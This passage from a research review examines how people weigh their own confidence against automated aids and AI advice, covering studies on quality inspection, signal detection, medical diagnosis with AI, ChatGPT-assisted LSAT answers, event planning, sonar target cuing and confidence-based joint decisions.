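If people only compare trust with self-confidence, *b* and *c* are equal, provided both ratings use the same scale, whereas *b* is zero if people judge only themselves. A researcher can distinguish between these views by giving people a better aid without changing their self-confidence. If they follow the better aid more, *b* is above zero. Raising trust and self-confidence by the same amount would test Lee and Moray's hypothesis more strictly, because reliance should then stay the same.

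People do better if they compare their self-confidence with their trust in the aid for each case rather than once overall. If the ship's operator compares only her general trust and general self-confidence, she will follow the aid on every contact or on none. Suppose she is 80% sure that a contact is harmless, but an aid that is right 90% of the time classifies it as a threat. Her odds are 4 to 1 for harmless, and the aid's are 9 to 1 for a threat. If the two err independently and threats are as common as harmless contacts, the combined odds are 9 to 4 for a threat, so she should follow the aid. She should overrule it only when she is more than 90% sure. With two possible answers, comparing confidence with trust is therefore the best policy, as long as both are accurate for that case.

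People's reliance does vary with their confidence from case to case. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which 27 people had initially disagreed with the AI. The odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. At that rate, someone who switched 75% of the time at the lowest confidence would switch about 25% of the time at the highest. This means *c* is above zero, but the analysis left out trust, so it can't show whether *b* is too.

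*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, a study of event planning by Colombatto and colleagues, measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI. Each predicted how much people relied on the AI's advice, and the effect of one did not depend on the level of the other. These results fit an equation for reliance that includes both kinds of confidence, although the evidence is correlational.

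*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) describes self-confidence as key to whether people accept an AI's recommendations. The researchers calculate that perfect control over people's self-confidence, which they call unrealistic, would improve joint performance by 47.6% where people rely on the AI too little and by 51.6% where they rely on it too much.

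### An alarm system better or worse than its users

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested Lee and Moray's hypothesis with 80 students at Tel Aviv University, who acted as quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of vertical bars whether a product was faulty. They made 60 decisions alone and then 200 with an alarm system. One second after each picture appeared, the system showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green cue for "pass".

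Working alone, the students had a *d*′ of 1.79, which corresponds to about 81% right. Half of them then worked with a system that was right 90% of the time, and half with one that was right 70% of the time. In each half, 20 of the 40 students learned after every decision whether they had been right. All the students had received this feedback in training.

| Alarm system | Feedback | System's own *d*′ | Joint *d*′ |
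|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right | No | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| 90% right | Yes | 2.60 | 2.48 |
| 70% right | No | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| 70% right | Yes | 1.05 | 1.61 |

Without feedback, the sensitivity of students using the better system was 0.60 lower than the system's own, and they did not do significantly better than people working alone. With feedback, the gap was only 0.12. Students using the weaker system did worse than people working alone, and feedback made no difference.

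The students also rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 5. After working alone, their confidence in their own decisions averaged about 3.5. After training with the system, trust averaged 3.35 for the better system and 2.53 for the weaker one. Students therefore trusted the better system no more than themselves, although it made about half as many errors as they did. This could explain why they followed it too little. But students who clearly trusted the weaker system less than themselves still followed some of its cues, although the hypothesis predicts that they would ignore it. Self-confidence was unrelated to how much students followed the cues or how well they did with the system.

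Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that their results don't support the hypothesis. The results also fit poorly with the rival view, because students followed the better system more even though they had no reason to think differently of themselves.

Trust seems to be a better predictor than self-confidence, since it correlated with following green cues (*r* = 0.31) and with joint sensitivity (*r* = 0.32). But these correlations pool data from both systems. Students with the better system trusted it more, followed it more and scored higher, so the quality of the system could produce both correlations even if trust had no effect.

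The experiment is also a limited test of Lee and Moray's idea. Each student gave one confidence rating for a whole block, so the results don't show whether they followed the cues on the pictures they felt unsure about. A 3 for confidence may not mean the same as a 3 for trust. Lee's operators chose when to use the automation, whereas the students saw a cue on every picture. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, points to a similar divide in earlier research. When automation is always present, its accuracy and the task's difficulty affect how much people depend on it, but a small body of research suggests that a combination of trust and self-confidence matters instead when people choose whether to turn it on.

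Wiczorek and Meyer argue that students should have ignored the weaker system. That is too strict if the system's errors were independent of the students' errors. A student with a *d*′ of 1.79 could then have raised it to about 1.98 by giving a 70% cue the appropriate small weight. On that assumption, the students gave the cues too much weight or weighted them inconsistently. Tiredness could also have lowered their scores, because the long block with the system always came last.

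Wiczorek and Meyer propose that people follow a good system too little and a poor one too much because they treat the system as a teammate. They want to contribute something themselves and also give their partner a say. Wiczorek and Meyer cite a study by Harvey and Fischer of advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they were offered. The effect of feedback fits this explanation loosely, since it led students to follow the better system more without raising their trust in it. However, Wiczorek and Meyer didn't measure the wish to contribute.

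### Seven ways to combine two judgements

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how efficiently people combine an aid's judgement with their own. They analysed data from 108 people who judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The task was hard because the split was about 52 to 48. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a *d*′ of 3. Participants saw the aid's judgement before each image and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

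Participants got about 84% right alone and about 90% right with the aid, but would have done better by copying its answer every time. Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' aided performance with the predictions of seven models. The table gives the joint *d*′ each model predicts for someone whose own *d*′ is 2, and the average amount by which its predictions exceeded participants' results.

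| Model | How it reaches a joint decision | Predicted *d*′ | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds the person's evidence and the aid's, weighting each by its source's *d*′ | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Adds them with equal weights | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Requires less evidence for the aid's answer than for the other, by exactly the right amount | 3.3 | 0.69 |
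| No/no | Answers "blue" only if both judge the image blue | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows whichever of the two is more accurate | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on a random 93% of trials and the person on the rest | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Tosses a coin when they disagree | 2.4 | −0.27 |

Optimal weighting is the ideal. The person and the aid each have a number that expresses how orange the image looks, and the model multiplies each number by its source's *d*′ before adding them. This puts the averages for orange and blue images *d*′(person)² + *d*′(aid)² apart. The standard deviation of the sum is the square root of that distance, so dividing one by the other gives

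*d*′(joint) = √(*d*′(person)² + *d*′(aid)²) = √(2² + 3²) = 3.6

or about 96% right. This model needs the strength of the aid's evidence as well as its answer, and two of the three experiments displayed it, for example as "Orange 2.14". The contingent criterion model needs only the aid's answer, and amounts to comparing confidence with trust on every image. The best-decides model makes that comparison once for the whole task.

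Probability matching came closest to participants' scores, but participants can't have been using it, because it would have tilted their answers much more strongly towards the aid's. Bartlett and McCarley therefore fitted two more flexible models. In one, people shift their criterion towards the aid's answer, but not far enough. The estimated shift was about 0.57 standard deviations, while the best shift was 1.19. In the other, each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, chosen at random. The two models fitted almost equally well.

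The two models differ in whether confidence affects metacognitive control. People who shift their criterion overrule the aid when their own evidence is strong, which is when they feel sure. If people instead follow the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, how sure they feel makes no difference, so their control sensitivity is zero. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the criterion shift because the fixed-share model fitted only if people's shares were spread evenly from never to always. The finding that confident people adopt an AI's answer less often also favours the criterion shift.

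Besides being small, the shift probably varied in size between people or from one image to the next, which may have lowered accuracy further. Someone with a *d*′ of 2 who always shifted by 0.57 would get about 92% right, slightly more than participants did.

The shortfall can't be attributed to either metacognitive knowledge or metacognitive control, because participants never rated their confidence or estimated their accuracy. They may have overrated themselves (despite feedback on at least 50 unaided trials), doubted the 93% figure, or wanted to decide for themselves. Matching the ideal model would have required a lot of knowledge, including how the strength of one's impressions relates to the chance of being right. But participants also did worse than if they had copied the aid, which would have required almost no knowledge.

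Participants also seem to have ignored the strength of the aid's evidence. The aid raised their *d*′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments that displayed this strength and by 0.55 in the one that didn't. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants were saving effort. The numbers were also hard to interpret. Given the aid's design, a strength of 0.3 meant it had about a 71% chance of being right and a strength of 1 meant about 95%, but participants knew only that higher was better.

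Later work found the same inefficiency. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability among 127 people. Participants fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions that gave them most reason to follow it. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people fell even further short of the best possible performance than in the more abstract task.

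Pairs of people seem to combine their judgements better than a person and an automated aid do. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid that stated its certainty were much less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. Poor knowledge of one's own accuracy should hamper both kinds of team, so it is probably not the only reason people use aids badly.

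### Who gains from recommendations?

An experiment on memory provides more direct evidence about self-knowledge. In *Metacognitive Awareness and Adaptive Recognition Biases*, Selmeczy and Dobbins (2012) had students study lists of words and then decide whether each word in a test was old or new. Before most of the test words, the students saw a recommendation, "Likely Old" or "Likely New", and they knew how often these recommendations were right. They rated their confidence in every answer. Some words came without a recommendation, so the researchers could measure self-knowledge unaffected by the advice.

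In the first experiment, 34 students received recommendations that were right 75% of the time. Before some tests, they studied the words deeply by judging whether each was abstract or concrete. Before others, they only checked whether each word's first and last letters were in alphabetical order, which leaves a weaker memory. In the second experiment, 35 students received some recommendations that were right 65% of the time and others that were right 85% of the time, labelled accordingly.

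| Test | Right without a recommendation | Right with one | Right if they had followed every one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak memory, 75% recommendations | 66.5% | 71.5% | 75% |
| Strong memory, 75% recommendations | 82.5% | 85.5% | 75% |
| 65% recommendations | 72% | 73% | 65% |
| 85% recommendations | 72% | 79% | 85% |

The students did better with the recommendations in every condition, though the gain from those that were 65% accurate could be due to chance. But whenever the recommendations were more accurate than the students, the students would have done even better by following all of them.

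These results help decide between the two views of self-confidence because each student was tested under different conditions. The difference in criterion between "Likely Old" and "Likely New" was larger when the recommendations were right 85% of the time (0.83) than when they were right 65% of the time (0.54), which contradicts the view that people judge only themselves. The difference was also larger when memory was weak (0.88) than when it was strong (0.48), so students took the quality of their own memory into account. However, strongly and weakly remembered words were in separate tests, so students may have judged each test as a whole rather than each word.

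Participants adjusted in the right direction but, like those in Bartlett and McCarley's study, not far enough. When their memory was weak, they moved their criterion about 0.44 standard deviations each way, but the best shift was about 1.2.

The students who gained most from the recommendations tended to know their own memory best. Selmeczy and Dobbins measured resolution with gamma, using only words without a recommendation. They then used each student's accuracy without recommendations to predict their accuracy with them, and checked whether adding gamma improved the prediction. Gamma explained a further 7% of the variance for weak memory, 5% for strong memory, and about 8% for each of the recommendations in the second experiment.

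Part of this effect may come from differences in memory. Gamma rises with accuracy, and in the weak-memory test the two correlated at 0.70. The researchers controlled for accuracy, but they estimated it from a limited number of words, so gamma could still reflect differences in memory that the estimate missed. A measure less dependent on accuracy, such as the M-ratio, would have provided stronger evidence. The researchers also didn't test whether students followed the recommendations mainly on words they felt unsure about, so the results link the gain to metacognitive knowledge but don't separately measure metacognitive control.

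Feedback after each answer didn't help students use the recommendations. Selmeczy and Dobbins point out that the students already knew how accurate the recommendations were and only had to adjust how much weight they gave them. That might explain why feedback helped Wiczorek and Meyer's students more. But those students' trust in the system didn't rise with feedback, so they may have learned something else from it.

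### Physicians thinking aloud

Jussupow and colleagues tried to observe how people weigh advice as they do it. They had 68 novice physicians, many of them still medical students, and 12 experienced radiologists think aloud while deciding from lung scans whether three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each participant made one decision without advice, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice. The advice supposedly came from an AI that was right 90% of the time. A table of lung measurements, displayed with the advice, always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

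In the main experiment, 77% of the 47 novices made the right diagnosis without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with incorrect advice. Of the 44 who noticed the incorrect advice, 36 had started with the right diagnosis, and at least 12 of those 36 abandoned it.

From these figures, the researchers estimate that novices would be right 87% of the time with an AI that was actually right 90% of the time. That is better than novices did alone but slightly worse than the AI alone, which fits poorly with the researchers' claim that physicians and AI together are better than automation alone.

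Researchers identified five patterns of decision making from the recordings, interviews and questionnaires. Self-monitoring means assessing one's own reasoning, and system-monitoring means assessing the AI's.

| Pattern | What the physician does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Sees that the AI agrees and decides quickly | A physician who formed the diagnosis from the advice has never tested it |
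| Belief conformity | Sides with whichever seems more capable, oneself or the AI | The physician doesn't check either judgement against the scan |
| Self-justification | Retraces the reasoning behind the original diagnosis | Without system-monitoring, the physician overlooks evidence for the AI's answer |
| System-justification | Looks for evidence that the AI is right, or for a fault that would explain why it is wrong | Without self-monitoring, the physician doesn't re-examine the original diagnosis |
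| Active consideration | Re-examines both judgements against the data | Usually leads to the right diagnosis |

Belief conformity resembles Lee and Moray's hypothesis that people compare their trust in automation with their self-confidence. One novice correctly thought that a patient had COPD, then saw that the AI disagreed. She wondered aloud how accurate the tool was and how accurate she was, and changed her diagnosis without looking at the scan again. According to Jussupow and colleagues, physicians turn to the data only when neither belief clearly outweighs the other. If so, comparing trust with self-confidence would be only the first stage of the decision, and some people would decide at that stage while others would not.

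One participant's decision to follow the AI was reasonable given what the researchers had told her, although they treat it as a failure. She believed the AI was right 90% of the time, and novices working alone were right 77% of the time, so anyone less than 90% sure of their own answer had good reason to defer to it. The AI's advice was in fact right only half the time. She decided hastily, since she could have checked the measurements, but she was wrong about the AI because the experiment had misinformed her.

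Other physicians had no such excuse for misjudging the AI. One correctly suspected COPD but settled on emphysema when the AI disagreed, a milder diagnosis that let him accept most of what he saw on the scan without contradicting the advice. Another dismissed incorrect advice on the mistaken assumption that the AI had received a badly rendered image. Physicians who explained the advice away like this were among the most confident, while those who accepted the AI's advice without checking it were the least confident.

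The 12 radiologists had nine years of experience on average. They ignored conflicting advice more often than the novices, even when it was correct, and were not significantly more accurate with either kind of advice. With so few radiologists, the experiment could have missed a large difference. Another 21 novices saw the advice only after the scan and the measurements. They based fewer diagnoses on the AI's answer and ignored it more often, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly from the main group's.

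Think-aloud recordings are good evidence of what people attended to and in what order. They can show that a physician mentioned the AI's advice before describing the scan, or that she noticed a conflict and went back to the measurements. A final diagnosis or confidence rating would not reveal this. But silence is weak evidence, because a physician who never mentions checking the measurements may still have glanced at them. Having to speak may also make people justify decisions they would otherwise make without giving reasons. And since people often can't tell where their feeling of certainty comes from, the reasons they give may not be what led to their decision.

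The recordings can't establish that better monitoring caused better decisions either. Physicians who re-examined both judgements may have been better at reading scans. Some patterns are also defined partly by their outcome. The researchers class a physician as favouring the AI if she follows it without checking and as ignoring it if she doesn't, so these labels can't explain why she did one or the other. Three decisions per person were too few to measure anyone's resolution or to show that a pattern was a lasting habit.

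A larger study could fill some of these gaps. Jussupow's *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making* describes an experiment in which 117 medical students and doctors each made 150 diagnoses from scans and rated their confidence, in one round without AI support and two with it. She expected those with better metacognition in the unsupported round to perform better with the AI and to rely on it more appropriately. The results do not seem to have been published yet. If the diagnoses were spread evenly over the rounds, each person made only 50 without support, half the minimum Rahnev recommends for measuring metacognition. In that case, differences between individuals may be hard to detect even with 117 people.

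## Does working with automation distort people's view of their own performance?

People who work with an automated aid often overestimate how well they are doing, but so do people who work alone. In the experiment that compared the two most directly, both groups overestimated by the same amount. There is better evidence that AI advice raises people's confidence in the AI and makes them more likely to leave out what the AI left out.

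The answer matters because researchers sometimes measure self-knowledge without the aid and assume that it stays the same with it. The earlier calculation of the ship's operator's knowledge loss and control loss made this assumption. Suppose the aid's presence makes her feel sure about 20 of the 40 contacts she would otherwise doubt, and that these 20 are no easier than the rest. She keeps them and hands over the other 20. She correctly identifies 51 of the contacts she was already sure about and 9.5 of the 20 she kept, and the aid gets 15 right, for a total of 75.5 instead of 81. A researcher who had only her unaided ratings would think she had ignored her doubts, and would count the missing 5.5 contacts as a control loss. They are actually a knowledge loss, because she no longer doubted the contacts she kept.

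The answer also depends on whether people are judging their own performance or their joint performance with the automation. An operator may judge her own ability to detect contacts quite accurately but overrate the joint results because she overrates the aid.

### Overrating the joint result

Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway studied whether nuclear control-room operators' trust in automation was related to how they judged their own performance in a simulator. Their paper, *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, reports a high correlation in knowledge-based scenarios, where operators have to reason from their understanding of the plant. Operators with high trust overestimated their performance, those with low trust underestimated it, and those in between judged it realistically. There was no correlation in rule-based scenarios, where operators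 can follow known procedures.

The researchers suggest that trust affects self-assessment. An operator who trusts the automation might well assume that it has dealt with whatever she hasn't checked. But self-assessment may also affect trust, since a crew that believes it handled a disturbance well may give the automation some of the credit. Alternatively, optimistic operators may rate everything highly. Optimism explains the rule-based scenarios less well, unless following a procedure makes it so obvious how things are going that even optimists are unlikely to misjudge it.

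The abstract doesn't give the sample size, the measures or the size of the correlation. Another Halden simulator study with both kinds of scenario, *Crew Situation Awareness, Diagnoses, and Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Process Disturbances*, had eight crews. If the trust study was that small, one or two unusual crews could have produced much of the pattern. To show that trust was the cause, researchers would have to vary it, for instance by giving crews different information about the automation's reliability before identical scenarios.

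Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, studied people who used ChatGPT to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The figures here come from the article's 2025 preprint, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions and had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Participants thought they had got 16.5 right on average, an overestimate of 3.5.

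Participants also thought that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 questions right, 4 more than it did. (The spread of the answers implies that a few people entered impossible numbers above 20, so this average is probably slightly too high.) Misjudging the AI could therefore account for the whole overestimate. About 59% of participants said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, pasting in questions and accepting the answers without checking. Someone who does that and believes the AI gets 17 or 18 questions right will naturally expect a similar score, even if she judges her own ability accurately.

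*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's press release about the article, presents AI as the cause of the overestimation. The preprint's second study, which had its own group without AI, doesn't support this. The researchers promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Alone (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
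| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| Type 2 area | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised participants' scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5. Participants overestimated their scores, but no more with ChatGPT than without it. In the first study, the bias estimated with a statistical model was about twice as large among ChatGPT users as in the earlier sample. That comparison is weaker because the earlier participants were in a different study, and the question about their score didn't mention AI.

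The second study has weaknesses too. In the preprint, the researchers don't report whether they assigned people to the two groups at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked alone but only 5 of the 250 who used ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly. If people who rush overestimate themselves more, those who worked alone would have overestimated themselves more as a group without these exclusions.

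ChatGPT may have changed which people misjudged their own performance. Using a model, Fernandes and colleagues found the Dunning–Kruger effect among people working alone but not among those using ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the AI may have made people equally skilled without making them more aware of how well they were doing. Scores varied much less with ChatGPT, and a score that mostly reflects the AI's answers is a poor measure of the person's own ability.

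In both studies, the higher people rated their technical understanding of AI, the more they overestimated their scores (*r* = 0.21 and 0.20), and they didn't get more questions right. In the press release, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy "might be very technical" and not much help in using AI well. But the correlation explains only about 4% of the variance, and people rated their own knowledge on the questionnaire. People who generally overrate themselves will overrate both their understanding of AI and their test scores. The result is therefore poor evidence that learning about AI harms self-assessment.

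### Does the aid change confidence in oneself?

In the first LSAT study, participants also estimated how many questions they could answer without ChatGPT. The average estimate was 11.6 both before and after the task, so answering 20 questions with ChatGPT hadn't inflated it. It was probably too high, though, since the earlier sample had got an average of 9.5 right.

The event-planning experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, by Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, measured confidence before and after each task. In the first, 200 participants planned four events each and requested the AI's advice for 81% of all events. Self-confidence rose more when people declined the advice than when they took it. But people chose whether to take the advice, so those who declined may have already differed from the others, or may have declined for events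 they found easy.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 146 of 300 people to receive AI advice on two of the four events, while the rest planned every event alone. Self-confidence after the task was the same in both groups once the researchers allowed for its starting level (*p* = 0.999), so the figures don't show an average boost, although the researchers conclude that advice "causally boosts" self-confidence. They did find an interaction (*p* = 0.042), in which ratings before and after the task were less closely related among people who received advice. With ratings in standard deviations, the slope was 0.68 with advice and 0.79 without. If the effect is real, advice pulled people's self-confidence towards the middle, so that those who began one standard deviation below average ended up about 0.11 higher than they would have without advice, and those who began one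 standard deviation above average ended up about 0.11 lower.

The question was also ambiguous. Participants rated how confident they had been "in planning this event", and some may have included the AI's contribution in their answer. Advice had a clearer effect on confidence in the AI, raising it by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. Neither kind of confidence differed significantly between the groups before the last event, which everyone planned alone.

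Confidence might move towards the middle because people adopt the AI's level of confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used facts such as a person's occupation and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. They always entered their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so these ratings reflect their view of their own judgement. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants' own predictions were right 64% of the time.

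The gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's shrank when they started working with it (*d* = 0.42), whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or decided by itself. In the last 40 predictions, which participants made without the AI, the gap was still smaller than at the start (*d* = 0.30). Half of the participants were told after every prediction whether they had been right, and for them the gap was no longer significantly smaller at the end (*p* = 0.09). For those without this feedback, it was still smaller (*d* = 0.41).

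Moving towards the AI's confidence made calibration worse for most participants, because their accuracy didn't improve and 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI during the collaboration. If someone who is right 64% of the time goes from 70% to 76% confidence, her overconfidence doubles from 6 points to 12. Her resolution could stay the same, but she would hand over fewer cases to an aid that is right 75% of the time, since she now expects to beat it more often.

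Li and colleagues also found that more accurate participants were slightly more confident than others at the start (*r* = 0.17) but not later (0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards). A drop of that size could be due to chance. The correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show whether individuals became worse at recognising their own errors.

The experiment's main difficulty is that no participants worked alone throughout. Familiarity with a task can raise confidence without raising accuracy, and most participants' confidence started below the AI's, so any general rise would have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started above the AI became less confident, but people with unusually high ratings in one block tend to have less extreme ratings in the next anyway.

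A better argument against practice as the explanation is that the gap widened slightly after the AI was removed (*d* = 0.12), when more practice should have narrowed it further. Working with the AI probably affected people's confidence, but not necessarily through the confidence it displayed. As an adviser, the AI agreed with participants' first answers about 69% of the time, which may have reassured them. The researchers could have tested this by giving some participants an AI with the same answers but an average confidence of 65%. If people adopt the AI's confidence, that version should have made many of them less sure of themselves.

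### Recognising errors

In the second LSAT study, the type 2 area was practically the same with ChatGPT as without it, even though this measure normally rises with accuracy and people with ChatGPT got 67% of questions right, compared with 49% for those working alone. Metacognitive efficiency may therefore have been lower with ChatGPT.

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people would make up for steps missing from the AI's plans. They secretly removed one important step from each plan in their first experiment and three steps in their second.

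| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with the missing step, people choosing advice | 15% | 30% |
| Missing steps supplied, advice assigned at random | 18% | 25% |
| Overall completeness, advice assigned at random | 56% | 44% |

The second experiment assigned advice at random, so it shows that advice made people more likely to leave these steps out. The effect was smaller than the first experiment suggested, perhaps because people who choose to ask for advice are less thorough to begin with. The steps were easy to forget, since even people without advice omitted three-quarters of them. Advice still made the plans more complete overall, but GPT-4 wrote the advice and scored the plans, so the scoring may have favoured its own wording.

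The omissions could reflect a failure of either knowledge or control. Some participants may not have noticed that anything was missing. Others may have suspected the plan was incomplete and submitted it anyway, despite a $10 bonus for the most complete plan. Asking participants how likely their plan was to lack an important step would have helped distinguish these cases. In the first experiment, among people who took advice, those who were more confident wrote slightly less complete plans, and the researchers inferred that advice disrupts calibration. In the second, advice had no significant effect on the relation between self-confidence and completeness (*p* = 0.15).

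Fatigue may make errors harder to recognise even when performance does not decline. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. Participants searched sonar images, marked possible targets and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. They stayed awake for about 24 hours and did the task at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12.30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each participant did one of the first two sessions unaided. In the other three, an automated aid circled possible targets, some wrongly.

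| | Alert, no aid | Alert, with aid | 12.30 a.m., with aid | 7 a.m. next day, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Type 2 area | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence in false alarms | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |

When participants were alert, the aid made no clear difference to how well they detected targets or judged their own performance. After a night awake, they found as many targets as before, but their confidence was worse at separating real targets from false alarms because they had become surer of the false alarms and no surer of the real targets. The evidence for this decline is moderate, since the data are about five times as likely if the type 2 area differed between the alert session and the last one as if it didn't. Participants also trusted the aid less the longer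 they were awake, but they still accepted its false cues and rejected its correct ones at about the same rates.

A supervisor who looked only at how many targets an operator found would miss such a decline. The experiment doesn't show whether the aid contributed to the decline or protected detection from fatigue, because nobody worked without the aid while tired.

Practice could also explain part of the decline, because the tired sessions always came last. By the final session, participants took 73 minutes instead of 103 and had a lower false-alarm rate. They may have stopped marking objects that looked only slightly suspicious. If so, the remaining false alarms would have been the most convincing ones, which would have lowered the type 2 area even if participants knew their own accuracy as well as before. The measure covers only the objects people marked, so it can't show whether they had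 doubts about areas where they missed a target.

### Which designs support a causal claim?

| Experiment | What people judged | Comparison | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control rooms | Their performance while using automation | Operators with more or less trust | A correlation, with no direction of cause |
| LSAT, first study | Their score with ChatGPT | An earlier sample without AI | Little about cause, because the samples came from different studies |
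| LSAT, second study | Their score, with or without ChatGPT | Two groups recruited for the same study | The effect of ChatGPT, if the groups were alike |
| Event planning, first study | Their own planning and the AI | People who took or declined advice | A correlation, because people chose |
| Event planning, second study | Their own planning and the AI | Random assignment to advice or none | The effect of advice on confidence and omissions |
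| Income prediction | Their own answers | The same people before, during and after AI use, with feedback assigned at random | The effect of feedback, but not the separate effects of the AI and practice |
| Undersea detection | The objects they marked | The same people with and without the aid when alert, and with it when tired | The effect of the aid on alert people, but not the separate effects of fatigue and practice |

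None of these experiments directly tests whether an aid makes people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The procedure used by Li and colleagues comes closest, because participants committed to an answer and rated it before seeing the AI's. If it also included a randomly assigned group that made all 120 predictions alone, and measured each person's resolution in every block, it could show whether self-knowledge measured without an aid still holds when people use one.

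## When does combining human and machine confidence improve decisions?

A person and an automated aid can decide better together than either does alone if their confidence indicates which of them is right when they disagree. This works best when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If the aid is much more accurate, always following it is usually best, unless the person can identify a group of cases where she does better.

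### Taking the more confident answer

The simplest way to combine two judgements is to take the more confident one. *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to research on pairs of people. In an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues (2010), two people each decided which of two brief displays contained an odd item, and discussed it if they disagreed. When both were about equally good at spotting the item, the pair was more accurate than its better member alone. Koriat (2012) showed that taking the more confident person's answer can produce the same advantage without discussion. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) found that this rule can work as well as discussion, especially for people of similar ability.

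Suppose the ship's operator has a colleague with the same record as hers, 70% right with a type 2 area of 0.71. If there are two possible answers and the two people err independently, then

joint accuracy = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*A* = 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.71 = 0.79

where *p* is their accuracy and *A* is the area. The first term covers the contacts they both get right. The second covers their disagreements, in which exactly one of them is right, and *A* is the chance that this is the more confident one (if they toss a coin when equally confident). Together they gain 9 points. If their confidence were worthless, *A* would be 0.5 and they would still score 70%.

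The formula assumes that both people mean the same thing by "sure". If the colleague said "sure" about everything, the rule would favour the colleague's answers even when they were wrong. The rule can also backfire on questions that mislead most people, such as the capital of Australia, because the surer of two people may well be the one who says Sydney.

Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the rule on a task closer to an operator's work. Their 100 participants steered two simulated robots through a doorway, for six seconds each, then chose the one that responded faster and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers excluded 20 people, mainly because their accuracy was low or their ratings hardly varied, and paired the data from the remaining 80 in all 3,160 possible combinations. When the members of a pair disagreed, the more confident member's answer was right more often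 than the better member's answer (*p* < 0.0001). That *p*-value is too small, because the test treats the pairs as independent even though each person appears in 79 of them.

The advantage disappeared when one member was more than 8 percentage points more accurate than the other, which is close to what the formula predicts. Participants averaged 67% accuracy and an area of about 0.6, so the rule should add about 4 points to a pair's average accuracy. A member more than 4 points above the pair's average, and so about 9 points above their partner, would do better alone.

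Resolution mattered too. When both members had areas below 0.55, the better member did better alone than the pair did. When both had areas above 0.65, the researchers report a clear gain, but their *t* statistic of 1.39 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.17. The members of each pair had also driven on separate trials, so nothing odd about a single trial could mislead both, an advantage that real pairs lack.

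### A simulated aid for robot operators

Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, replaced the second person with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence ratings came from earlier participants who had done the task at the same difficulty. Forty-two people saw ratings from earlier participants with areas of at least 0.65, and 38 saw ratings from those with areas of 0.55 or less. Everyone answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer.

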